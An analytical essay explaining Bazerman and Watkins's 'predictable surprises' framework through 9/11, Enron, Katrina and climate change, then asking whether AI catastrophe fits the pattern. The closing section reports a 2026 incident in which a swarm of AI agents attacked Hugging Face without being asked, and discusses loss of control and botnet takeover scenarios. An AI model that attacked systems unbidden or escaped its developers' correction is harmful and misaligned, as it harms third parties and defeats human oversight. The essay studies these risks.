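# Bazerman and Watkins's "Predictable Surprises" and Foreseeable AI Catastrophes

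## What is a predictable surprise, and why do leaders fail to prevent one?

A predictable surprise is a disaster that catches an organization off guard even though its leaders had the information needed to anticipate it. The term comes from Max Bazerman, who studies decision-making and negotiation at Harvard Business School, and Michael Watkins, then a colleague there and now a professor of leadership at IMD, a business school in Lausanne. They set out the idea in a 2003 *Harvard Business Review* article and expanded it into a book, *Predictable Surprises* (2004). The book opens with two then-recent disasters, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the collapse of the energy company Enron. Its middle chapters explain why people fail to act on what they know, and its last part covers prevention.

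Bazerman and Watkins began collaborating in the weeks after 9/11. In the preface to his later book *The Power of Noticing*, Bazerman recalls waking night after night with the image of the second plane and going to his desk to list what the US government had known beforehand. When he described the list to Watkins over coffee, Watkins pulled out a file already labelled "Predictable Surprises".

Definitions of a predictable surprise vary in what they require leaders to have known. In a passage from the book that Irons (2006) quotes in *Hurricane Katrina as a Predictable Surprise*, Bazerman and Watkins write that leaders "unquestionably had all the data and insight they needed" to see a crisis coming. Bazerman (2006), in *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise*, writes in the abstract that the necessary information "was available", and on the next page that leaders had "prior awareness" of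 it. These conditions differ because a warning in a field office's filing cabinet is available even if the organization's leaders are not aware of it. IBTimes UK's *UK floods*, a commentary that draws on the book, calls such warnings "unknown knowns", facts that someone in the organization knows and its leaders do not. Bazerman and Watkins count a failure as a predictable surprise in either case, so the definition has to cover leaders who could have had the information by asking.

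They also give six characteristics. Irons, who used them to judge the flooding of New Orleans in 2005, condensed them to four by folding two into their neighbours. Unfolded, they are:

1. Leaders know that a problem exists and that it will not solve itself.
2. People in the organization realize that the problem is getting worse.
3. Fixing it costs a great deal now, and the benefit comes later.
4. The cost of prevention is certain, while the loss it averts is uncertain, though potentially larger.
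5. People tend to keep the status quo for as long as it functions.
6. A vocal minority gains from inaction and works against leaders who try to change things.

The third and fourth make prevention thankless even for a competent leader. If the spending works, the disaster never happens, so nobody can point to it. As Bazerman notes, leaders can expect little reward for averting something the public never knew was a threat.

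### September 11 and Enron

For 9/11, the argument rests on a sequence of events that were no secret. In 1993 terrorists bombed the World Trade Center. In 1994 hijackers seized an Air France plane and tried to turn it into a missile aimed at the Eiffel Tower. In 1995 the US government learned of a failed plot to hijack eleven American airliners over the Pacific at once and to crash a light plane full of explosives into CIA headquarters. (In *The Power of Noticing* Bazerman gives what looks like the same plot as twelve planes in 1994.)

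On 11 September 1996, exactly five years before the attacks, the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, published a report on aviation security with "urgent issues" in its title. According to IBTimes UK, the report warned that the terrorist threat inside the United States was more serious and extensive than officials had believed. The office and the Gore Commission, led by Vice President Al Gore, documented lax screening at airport checkpoints by badly paid staff with minimal training. Any frequent flyer knew that a small knife would get through. Then, on 6 August 2001, the CIA's daily brief to the president included a heading that said Bin Laden was determined to strike in the US.

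Bazerman concedes that nobody knew, and arguably nobody could have known, that terrorists would use four planes against New York and Washington. But he argues that the government had all the data it needed to know that airline security had dangerous holes, that attackers could exploit them in a variety of ways, and that the holes needed urgent attention. So leaders could predict the type of disaster, but not its date, method or target. The 9/11 Commission later concluded that the attacks "should not have come as a surprise", though that conclusion may reflect hindsight bias, the tendency to see a past event as more predictable than it was.

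Whether prevention was worth the money, given what people knew at the time, depends on which measure one prices and whose losses one counts. Bazerman puts the cost of sealing every cockpit door at about $1 billion and holds that this alone would have stopped the September 11 attacks. An anonymous blogger disagreed in a 2005 review, *Predictable Surprises, by Bazerman and Watkins*. Using the book's figures, the reviewer calculated that the airlines came out ahead by opposing new security measures even if the chance of a disaster was 10% a year, and called their opposition reasonable even against a total loss of nearly $50 billion. But the doors alone would pay for themselves if they cut the chance of a $50 billion attack by about two percentage points over their lifetime. Much of the loss also fell on people who had no stake in an airline. Bazerman and Watkins want to explain, in large part,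 how a decision can be sensible for the airlines and still terrible for the country.

Enron is the less dramatic case and in some ways the clearer one. A company's auditor is supposed to tell investors whether they can trust the accounts, but the company chooses the auditor and pays the fee. In the years before Enron fell, the big accounting firms also sold consulting, often to the companies they audited. Joe Murtagh, in a business column for Westfair Online that draws on the book, writes that the firms' consulting revenues and profit margins were growing at twice the rate of those from audits. An auditor who challenged a client's accounts therefore risked losing more and more income. Arthur Levitt, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, proposed significant reforms well before the collapse. The accounting industry lobbied against them, and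 the political system stonewalled him. Enron's accounts turned out to be fraudulent, and both the company and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed.

Here again, the type of event was predictable. Few outsiders could have named Enron, but anyone who looked at how auditors were paid could expect some large audit to fail. Bazerman had examined the problem by 1997, when he published *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* with Morgan and Loewenstein. He complains that after the collapse, politicians and journalists blamed a few evildoers and did not address the incentives that had produced them.

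### Why people who know do not act

Most people name one cause when asked why nobody prevented a disaster. Bazerman considers this a mistake and borrows an example from the psychologist Ann McGill, in which people argue over whether promiscuity or lack of birth control causes teenage pregnancy, when both obviously do. He and Watkins sort the causes of predictable surprises into cognitive, organizational and political barriers, and they argue that a remedy aimed at one kind leaves the others in place.

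The cognitive barriers are common errors of judgment. Bazerman's 2006 paper covers five.

*Positive illusions* come in two main forms. People expect their own future to be brighter than other people's, and they believe they can control things they cannot. Experienced dice players, for example, think a soft throw produces a low number. Bazerman sees the same illusion of control in the hope that someone will invent a technology that makes climate change go away.

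*Egocentrism* is self-serving judgment about blame and fairness. The United States blames emerging nations for burning rainforests and expanding their economies, while those nations blame the West for its industrialization and consumption. Both sides may believe what they say. People first settle on the outcome that suits them, then adjust their idea of fairness to fit it, and they can do this more easily when the facts are unclear.

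People also *overdiscount the future*. Many would take $20,000 today over $24,000 in a year, turning down a 20% return. Bazerman describes a leading university that renovated its buildings with cheap, energy-inefficient products to stay within the construction budget. It gave up returns that its finance office would have been delighted to earn on the endowment.

*Omission bias* is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by not acting. The standard demonstration is Ritov and Baron's *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990). They told subjects to imagine that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would kill some children. Subjects gave the highest death rate among vaccinated children at which they would still vaccinate. A parent who cares only about the child's survival should accept any rate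 below 10 in 10,000. Most subjects answered well below 9, and by Bazerman's account many would not accept a single death from the vaccine. Subjects were more reluctant when told that the deaths would fall on a "risk group", even though the overall probability stayed the same and no test was available to show who belonged to it.

*Omission Bias in Vaccination Decisions* disputes this reading. It argues, on conceptual and methodological grounds, that the earlier studies had not convincingly shown a general reluctance to vaccinate, or that such a reluctance would be a bias. Bazerman pairs omission bias with *status quo bias*, the preference for keeping things as they are, for which he has evidence from outside the laboratory. In European countries where people must sign up to donate their organs, between 4 and 28% are donors, compared with 86 to 100% where people are donors unless they opt out.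 We can learn little from this gap about how people weigh acts against omissions, since some of it may be inertia, but inertia is enough to keep a bad arrangement in place.

The last cognitive barrier is *lack of vividness*. People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily an example comes to mind, so a threat that has never materialized feels remote. Americans can picture selling their SUVs and taking the bus to work more easily than they can picture a rising sea, to which their emissions contribute, displacing millions of Bengalis. The danger becomes vivid only when the disaster happens, which is too late to prevent it. The United States, for example, gave homeland security a cabinet post only after 9/11.

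An institution without any of these biases could still fail because of organizational barriers. These are failures in how it gathers information about a threat (scanning), combines it (integration), rewards it (incentives) and remembers it (learning).

A *scanning* failure occurs when nobody is looking for the threat. When Bazerman wrote about climate change, no unit of the US government was responsible for collecting and analysing information on it and turning that into policy. An *integration* failure occurs when several people each have part of the information and nobody combines it. Before 9/11, the FBI, the CIA, the Federal Aviation Administration, the White House and Congress each had some of the information needed to prevent an attack, but nobody in particular was responsible for preventing one. Roderick Kramer, quoted in SecurityInfoWatch, described intelligence in that period as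 "stalled, stovepiped, withheld, distorted, or simply ignored".

*Incentives* fail when the safe course for each employee is to do the job as written and leave the looming problem to someone else. They also fail for leaders, because a slow-building threat often outlasts any one leader's tenure. Bazerman and Watkins imagine such a leader wondering why anyone should face criticism over a problem that will probably not erupt before they leave.

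The New Orleans levees that Irons studied are an example of a failure in *learning*. In the early 1980s an engineering firm warned that dredging the 17th Street Canal could lead to a "blow-out" of its levee. In 1993 a construction company told the Army Corps of Engineers, which built the floodwalls, that the soil and foundations there were too weak to build on. The Corps fought the company over the contract and won. In 2004 officials rehearsed their response to an imaginary hurricane and found serious weaknesses, but the follow-up exercise on evacuation never got funding. Hurricane Katrina broke through the canal's floodwall the next year.

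The political barriers differ from the others because somebody wants leaders not to act. A small group with a lot at stake usually has more influence over a policy than a large public with a mild interest in it. The group can *lobby*, as the accounting firms did against Levitt and as the airlines did against tighter security because of its cost and inconvenience. It can *donate* to the right politicians so that a bill never comes to a vote. It can also *obfuscate*. The tobacco industry knew about the hazards of smoking well before public health officials did, and it spread confusion to delay measures against smoking. Bazerman accuses the coal, oil and car industries of the same tactic on climate change, first over whether it existed, then over whether humans caused it, then over how large it would be.

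Calling for more study is the politest way to lobby against action, and Ritov and Baron's risk-group result suggests why it works. People hesitate to act when they sense that a relevant fact is missing, even if nobody can supply it. The kinds of barrier reinforce one another in other ways too. Bazerman observes that the groups with the most to lose from action are the quickest to develop positive illusions about the threat, so much of their lobbying may be sincere.

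### Recognition, prioritization, mobilization

The barriers explain why organizations fail. To identify where a given organization failed, Bazerman and Watkins divide prevention into three tasks. *Recognition* is seeing the threat, *prioritization* is ranking it high enough among other concerns, and *mobilization* is committing resources to stop it. Failure at any one of them is enough to allow the disaster. The book recommends tools for each task, and Bazerman uses the same three tasks for diagnosis in the 2006 paper.

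Bazerman finds that before 9/11, Bill Clinton's administration recognized the danger, since the Gore Commission had put it in writing, but failed to give it priority, and that George W. Bush's administration later failed to recognize it. The first finding is persuasive, but the second is harder to reconcile with the CIA brief of August 2001, which told the president himself about the threat. Perhaps the brief was too vague to count as recognition of a threat to aviation, or perhaps the administration saw the danger and ranked it low. Bazerman later acknowledged that the two kinds of failure can be hard to separate. He told the Harvard Gazette for *Missed opportunities* (2014) that leaders who ask themselves whether they failed to notice or noticed and failed to act will often find the answer "somewhere in the middle", partly because people are happier not learning bad news.

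Okoli (2021), in *Was the COVID-19 pandemic a predictable surprise?*, had the same difficulty classifying governments' mistakes in the pandemic, and criticized the scheme for treating the tasks as separate and sequential. Late lockdowns counted as failures of both recognition and prioritization. A failure of prioritization also led to a failure of recognition when governments put hospitals ahead of care homes and then lost track of how bad things were in the homes.

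Bazerman diagnosed climate change as a predictable surprise before the worst had happened. Scientists could not tell which disasters would come, when, or how large they would be, but they agreed that the problem was real and serious. He estimated that complying with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on cutting greenhouse gas emissions, would have cost the United States between $50 billion and $100 billion a year, and that doing nothing would cost more later. Because the scientific consensus was so strong, he argues that the main failure was in prioritization rather than recognition. Shorter-term concerns took precedence, partly because of industry lobbying. In his view, mobilization would not happen until the government made the issue a priority.

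The Bush administration had implied that it did not recognize climate change at all. Bazerman does not believe this, and treats such statements as political cover for a decision to give the problem low priority. He may well be right, but his diagnosis relies heavily on judging what leaders privately think. A leader who denies a problem may have failed to recognize it, or may have recognized it and not want to admit giving it low priority. More evidence might help in the first case but would do nothing in the second.

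The anonymous reviewer objected more bluntly to the example, arguing that people have discussed global warming in public since the 1930s and most now accept it, so it is "certainly predictable, but hardly a surprise". The best reply is Bazerman's point about 9/11, that the surprise lies in the particular event. A city's leaders can know for decades that the sea is rising and still be unprepared when a flood comes. Bazerman also predicts that when the disaster begins, leaders will deny that they had any reason to expect one so massive.

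His last refinement is to specify which leaders failed. Clinton and Gore may well have recognized climate change and made it a priority, but Congress had done neither, and the administration could not mobilize a response without it. American support for Kyoto was therefore doomed, even with the most pro-environment vice president in a generation.

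## Can a predictable surprise be identified before it happens?

Bazerman and Watkins intend their idea to identify predictable surprises before they happen. *EXTRA, EXTRA/Predicting the predictable surprise*, in American City & County, presented the book to local officials as a way to anticipate disasters, with six danger signals to look for. But 9/11 and Enron were both over when the book appeared. An explanation usually fits the cases that suggested it, so identifying the next disaster is a harder test.

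### Hindsight

Hindsight bias can make any past disaster look predictable. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the bias in three experiments with Israeli students, reported in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003).

In Fischhoff's first experiment, each student read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying how the event had ended, but each group was given a different ending, so three of the four were false. Students who read only the passage gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across all his events. In every one, students who were told that an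 outcome had happened rated it more likely than students who were not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

In the second experiment, he asked students to answer as if they had never learned the outcome. They still rated it 9.2 points higher than students who hadn't learned it. In the third, he asked students to guess how others who didn't know the outcome had answered, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. People who judge what a past leader should have foreseen face the same task as the students in the third experiment.

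The students also rated how much each fact in the passage mattered, and these ratings are a bigger problem for Bazerman and Watkins. Students who thought the British had won gave much more weight to British officers having learned caution after some sharp defeats than students who thought the Gurkhas had won did. Hindsight can't have produced the Gore Commission's report, which was dated before the attacks, but it can affect which reports an analyst selects. In the weeks after the attacks, Bazerman listed what the government had known, and by then he knew which facts to look for. Fischhoff's research grew partly out of a similar case. In *Judgment and Decision Making* he credits Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of Pearl Harbor, which examined how people came to blame the naval commander for missing signals buried in noise.

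Attempts to repeat the experiments have had mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found the bias again, at about 0.6 standard deviations. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a replication database, lists two later attempts, from 2024 and 2025, as failures. Hundreds of other papers report the bias in settings as different as medicine and labour disputes, so it is probably real, but subtracting ten points from the apparent likelihood of 9/11 would not reliably correct for it.

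None of this means 9/11 was unforeseeable. Fischhoff accepts that people can learn from an outcome how likely it was, especially when similar events recur. He objects to blaming decision-makers for errors in a fallible system without trying to improve it. Bazerman partly agrees, since he wanted the incentives fixed after Enron, but he also writes that America's leaders "failed miserably" before 9/11. The hindsight objection is weaker against his case for better aviation security than against his verdict on the leaders, because the weaknesses at the checkpoints had been documented before the attacks.

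### Warnings that came to nothing

In the blog post *Hindsight bias*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on rationality and AI risk, supposes that the authorities had some minor warnings of an al-Qaeda plot before 9/11, but probably also had warnings of mafia activity, nuclear material for sale and an invasion from Mars. To stop the attacks without hindsight, they would have had to act on every warning that looked equally serious, which would have taken far more resources than acting only on the one that came true.

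Bazerman and Watkins do not count the warnings that no disaster followed. The anonymous reviewer of 2005 complained that the book rests largely on two examples and asked for more, but more disasters would not supply that count. Irons added Hurricane Katrina and Okoli added the pandemic, and both applied the label after the event. Suppose, for illustration, that clear warnings came before nine out of ten disasters. If there were also equally clear warnings of 891 disasters that never happened, then only 9 warnings in 900 were right, and the chance of disaster after a warning is 1%. With 9 false alarms instead of 891, it is 50%. The disasters are the same in both cases, so collecting them cannot show which rate is correct.

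A commenter on Yudkowsky's post replied that he doubted there were credible warnings about Mars, and that he would like the FBI to work on the mafia and the nuclear material too. This answer is incomplete but fair, because only some warnings are serious, and many of those deserve some action even if most come to nothing.

False alarms are also hard to count, because a warning that led people to prevent a disaster can look like one that was wrong. Dominic Johnson and Elizabeth Madin, in *Paradigm Shifts in Security Strategy* (2008), a chapter on why states adapt late to new threats, point out that a very adaptable state might prevent 99 disasters out of 100 and that the successes would rarely make the news. So the false-alarm rate is unknown, and it may be lower than it seems. Bazerman quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that no scientific principle makes every alarming possibility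 turn out benign on investigation. That leaves open how many turn out to be real, and the book gives no rate.

### When does prevention pay?

The missing rate matters because it is the probability that a leader needs in order to decide. A measure that costs *C* and prevents a share *s* of a loss *L* saves *p* × *L* × *s* on average, where *p* is the probability of the disaster over the measure's lifetime. Prevention therefore pays when

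*p* > *C* ÷ (*L* × *s*).

If the probability is below this threshold, doing nothing is reasonable, even if the disaster then happens.

For aviation security, the cheap option is Bazerman's sealed cockpit doors, at about $1 billion. The anonymous reviewer gives a "full cost of nearly $50 billion", which could mean the loss from the attacks or the price of a full set of security measures. If it is a price, it covers far more than doors, and the two figures do not contradict each other. The table shows the threshold for each, with losses chosen only for illustration.

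| Assumed loss | Doors ($1 billion), preventing all of it | Doors, preventing half | Full measures ($50 billion), preventing all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 2% | 4% | 100% |
| $100 billion | 1% | 2% | 50% |
| $500 billion | 0.2% | 0.4% | 10% |

If an attack would cause $100 billion in losses, doors that would prevent it entirely are worth buying when its chance is above 1%. If the doors last twenty years, that threshold is roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance each year. The full set of measures is worth buying only if the chance of an attack is above 50%. The same warning could easily justify the doors but not the other measures, so it makes little sense to say that leaders should have acted unless we also specify what they should have done.

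The reviewer's defence of the airlines allowed for a 10% chance of disaster a year. At that rate, a $50 billion disaster would cost the country an average of $5 billion a year, five times the one-time cost of the doors. The defence is stronger on the size of the disaster. A typical passenger plane carried 78 people, so the deaths on 9/11 equalled those in 41 simultaneous crashes, which no airline could reasonably have expected. If a life is valued at $10 million, again for illustration, an airline that imagined losing everyone on one such plane would count a loss of $780 million. That is less than the cost of the doors, so the airline would not buy them even if it were certain of the crash. If it imagined losing eleven planes at once, it would count about $8.6 billion, and the doors would be worth buying if the chance of that loss were at least 12%.

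Bazerman replies that leaders could foresee the class of disaster if not its details. This does not settle the question, because size is one of the details, and here it determines whether prevention is worthwhile. His argument still holds, because the 1995 plot against eleven airliners gave the government evidence about size. That evidence was enough to take a large loss seriously, and when the loss is large, even a small probability justifies the doors. Bazerman does not need his stronger claim that in a predictable surprise "there is little uncertainty that a large disaster awaits", because a 2% chance can be reason enough to act and still leave plenty of uncertainty.

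### Forecasts made before the event

The best evidence that the framework can identify a predictable surprise in advance is a paper Bazerman wrote with Morgan and Loewenstein before Enron fell. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review in 1997, argued that audit failures were inevitable "even with the most honest auditors" and that the problems would get worse unless they were addressed. One of its reasons was the growth of consulting fees.

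Their reasoning came from experiments on self-serving judgment. Loewenstein and colleagues gave people the files of a real lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle, assigned them the role of plaintiff or defendant, and asked them to predict what a judge would award. Plaintiffs predicted much more than defendants. Paying people for accuracy did not help, and teaching them about the bias only convinced them that their opponent would have it. The gap shrank substantially when people learned their role after reading the files. Auditors are like the people who learned their role first, because they know who the client is before they open the books. In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence* (2000), Bazerman and Loewenstein urged the Securities and Exchange Commission to remove the conflicts of interest instead of pursuing better training or stronger sanctions.

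The 1997 article gets the mechanism right, but as a forecast it is otherwise vague, with no firm, date or probability for the next failure. It opens with the earlier case of Phar-Mor, a drugstore chain that had overstated its earnings by $985 million without its auditors catching it. After that and the savings and loan crisis, almost anyone could have predicted another bad audit. The claim that things would get worse was riskier, and Enron supports it, though one huge failure is weak evidence of a trend.

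Later experiments support the mechanism. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore gave 139 auditors five ambiguous cases, and those who imagined that the client had hired them were 30% more likely to approve its numbers. Koch and Salterio found that, among 144 German auditors, those keenest on good client relations proposed the smallest corrections (Newswise). The trade paper Accounting Today reported the first result under the headline *Paper's findings not new to profession*. If the headline is right, the profession already had the information, as Bazerman argues.

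Climate change is the other threat Bazerman named in advance, but climate scientists supplied the forecast of harm. The framework added a prediction of delay and later denial. Bazerman gives no date or size that could prove him wrong. A fair score would also include every other threat the book names, such as the crisis in US entitlement spending that the reviewer mentions, not just the one that materialized at Enron.

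### Why inaction proves little

Johnson and Madin give a reason to doubt that years of inaction mean informed people found a threat unconvincing. They examined seven turning points in US security policy since the Second World War, using a list that originated at the US Air War College. By their count, all seven followed a disaster that the country had neither expected nor prepared for, with three partial exceptions. For example, the cost of the Vietnam War was a surprise, though the war itself was not. The end of the Soviet Union was a disaster only for the Soviets, so Johnson and Madin count the invasion of Kuwait instead.

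They call this a "minitest", and it has the same weakness as the book, because a list of major changes leaves out the threats that the government handled quietly and those it ignored without harm. The list does show that large policy changes rarely came before a disaster. The same was true in accounting. Levitt's proposals had stalled before Enron fell, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which as Martin notes set up a board to monitor accounting firms, followed in 2002.

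Waiting for accidents before acting is sometimes sensible. Johnson and Madin acknowledge that, with dangerous roads or machinery, accumulated accidents may be the only way to tell whether a change is worth its cost. Waiting fails when a single disaster would be too large to accept, and identifying a predictable surprise in advance would be most useful in those cases.

### Earning the label in advance

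Bazerman and Watkins's six characteristics describe how a neglected threat looks, but many threats that come to nothing look the same. A threat should meet some further conditions before anyone calls it a predictable surprise:

1. *A dated warning.* Someone has described the type of disaster and how it would come about, in a document that leaders have or could get by asking.
2. *A probability and a period.* Without them the warning can never turn out to be wrong. Johnson and Madin suggest prediction markets as one source. In February 2003, traders paid $7.50 for a contract worth $10 if Saddam Hussein was out of power by the end of June, which implied a 75% chance.
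3. *A record of similar warnings.* This has to include the false alarms and, as far as anyone can tell, the disasters that prevention averted. Where no such record exists, the probability should be a wide range.
4. *A measure that pays.* The probability exceeds *C* ÷ (*L* × *s*) for a specific measure, over a plausible range of losses, and the losses include those that fall on outsiders.
5. *A barrier.* Leaders are failing to act because of a bias, a gap in the organization or pressure from a group that gains from delay. If they have looked at the same evidence and reached a lower probability for good reasons, they may be wrong, but that is an ordinary disagreement about the odds.

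## Does AI risk fit the pattern?

An AI catastrophe, meaning very large harm from advanced AI, could happen in two main ways. One is *misuse*, in which people use AI to do harm, such as cyberattacks or bioterrorism. The other is *loss of control*, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that a misused system may work exactly as its designers planned, and that a system can pursue the wrong goal even when everyone involved means well. Real cases may combine the two. But the evidence on misuse is better, so the six characteristics of a predictable surprise may fit misuse without fitting loss of control.

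Applying the idea to AI catastrophe extends Bazerman and Watkins's work. Watkins does advise managers on AI, and in the video *You can't afford to be a dinosaur* he describes two slides, one of a dinosaur admiring an incoming asteroid and one of a surfer on a very large wave. He tells leaders to be the surfer, by which he means embracing AI quickly while staying vigilant about its downsides, including serious misuse as AI agents become active in the world. The asteroid stands for falling behind, though, and he doesn't mention predictable surprises. His advice is sensible for a single firm, but every firm that follows it adds to the demand that makes it expensive for an AI lab, a company that develops the most capable models, to slow down.

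### What leaders know

The leaders of AI labs know that a problem exists, because they have said so. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, names loss of control, cyberattacks and bioterrorism among AI's risks. He also thinks the problem won't solve itself, and argues that labs must improve their models more slowly.

Amodei's most specific warning starts from an incident in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, without being asked to. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He specifies a mechanism, the scale of the damage and a period ending in September 2027. But he gives no probability, and "could" is compatible with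 either a 1% or a 60% chance.

On 12 November 2026, a group of nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites comments by Amodei and by Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, about AI's potential to destroy civilization. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that Amodei put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at 1 in 4, and that Musk spoke in 2023 of "civilization destruction". Neither man could now claim that he had never thought of the danger, but a leader can believe a danger exists without having information that would convince anyone else.

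The companies' statements about misuse are more concrete. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of others signed an open letter that warned of a "limited window" to prepare for widespread AI-enabled cyberattacks. The signatories asked governments to help protect hospitals and water systems, according to Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter*.

The broadest evidence on what specialists believe comes from researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries between September and November 2025. Over three rounds, the specialists answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and revised their answers, a process called the Delphi method. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm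 over the next five years. The top level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy.

The experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody took further precautions. They put the chance at 21% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, or 12% if governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. With the same efforts, the estimate for misalignment, the category closest to loss of control, fell from about 17% to 9%.

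These figures are probably too high. Some participants nominated themselves, and only 163 of the 826 people invited through trackable channels completed the survey. Each expert rated only risks in their own field, which they may be especially worried about. The panel gave all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with precautions, perhaps because people who have to divide 100 points among five boxes are reluctant to leave one nearly empty. Still, a tenth of the panel's figure for weapons and cyberattacks would be about 2%, which can be enough to justify a cheap precaution.

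Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, believes there is a much higher chance, about 50%, that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI (*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, 2026). He doesn't claim the figure is precise, and says it reflects how many basic disputes about AI remain open. He doesn't expect anyone to settle them before it is too late to change course. If he is right, a leader who waits for agreement has in effect decided not to act. But because his estimate rests on unresolved disputes, it is poor evidence that leaders already have the information they need.

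### Whether it is getting worse

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks their progress with a measure called the time horizon. Its staff time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to a model. A model with a time horizon of five hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person five hours, however long the model itself takes.

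In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours, from about one hour in March 2025. Growth has sped up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the historical doubling time at about 210 days and the 2025 figure at about 135. Horizons grow a little more than threefold in a year at the historical rate, compared with tenfold at the latest rate.

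Models are weaker on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Rising capability is fairly direct evidence that misuse is becoming a worse problem, since a model that can finish long software tasks can also help someone break into a network. It can help defenders too, so the danger may grow more slowly than the capability. Loss of control also requires a system to act against its developers' intentions, which time horizons do not measure. But Amodei fears that more capable agents would do far more damage even if they had the same faults as today's.

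Some of the best evidence on the pace of AI progress is not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examines how much AI was speeding up research at that lab. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's estimate as roughly double the earlier rate of progress, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times and most of the gain probably due to AI itself. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. A regulator who read the report could not check its conclusion. This resembles the integration failures before 9/11, except that a company has a commercial reason to withhold the information.

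### What prevention would cost

Bazerman and Watkins describe threats whose remedies require large sacrifices now and bring benefits only later. Slowing AI fits this description well. The writer Benjamin Todd estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $100 billion a year by July 2026, and a lab that slows down alone risks losing its share to rivals. Delaying medical progress could be a larger sacrifice. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later.

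AI risk fits less neatly with the idea that the downsides of prevention are certain while the harm it would avert is uncertain. The lost revenue is fairly predictable, but the lost cures are a forecast, and in his essay Amodei makes both that forecast and the warning. A reader who doubts his judgment about AI's powers has reason to discount both.

Loss of control and misuse also differ in how many people they could kill. Suppose, purely for illustration, that delaying AI by a year would cause 20 million deaths because cures would arrive later, but would cut the risk of a catastrophe by a tenth. If loss of control would kill all 8 billion people, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused as long as the chance of that catastrophe was above 2.5%. If misuse would kill 1 million people, the delay would cause more deaths than it prevented even if the attack were certain. A misuse catastrophe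 would have to be far larger to justify a general slowdown, so it makes sense to address smaller ones with less harmful measures.

The survey allows a rough estimate of what cheaper measures could be worth. The experts thought that pragmatic efforts would cut the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks by 9 percentage points. If the catastrophe would cost $100 billion, that reduction is worth $9 billion, or $900 million if the experts overestimated the effect tenfold. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask what the efforts would cost or which ones would work, so we can't tell from the survey whether the benefits would exceed the costs.

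Amodei also thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed one, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. This is a fair objection to counting every past year of inaction as a failure, though it also suits Amodei, who heads a lab that grew during those years.

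### Keeping things as they are

The status quo in AI is unusual because it is one of rapid change, which will continue if nobody intervenes. Omission bias therefore helps explain the behavior of governments better than that of labs. Building a dangerous model is an action, so the bias ought to make a lab cautious, whereas a government that leaves the lab alone is not acting. Swenson reports that President Trump has encouraged the companies to police themselves and that Congress has stopped short of regulating them.

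For labs, competition is a better explanation. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), Peter Slattery, one of the survey's researchers, says that competition leaves labs and governments with limited incentives to slow down or invest enough in safety. Labs do sometimes pause, though. After Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards.

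In *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, Roy-Stang and Davies (2025) discuss errors of judgment that might keep people from responding to AI risk. One is scope neglect. In an experiment they cite, people would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds and only $88 to save 200,000. Another is the bystander effect, in which each person sees that nobody else is acting and does nothing. They also warn that a run of good results from AI could make investors and governments overlook a rare disaster.

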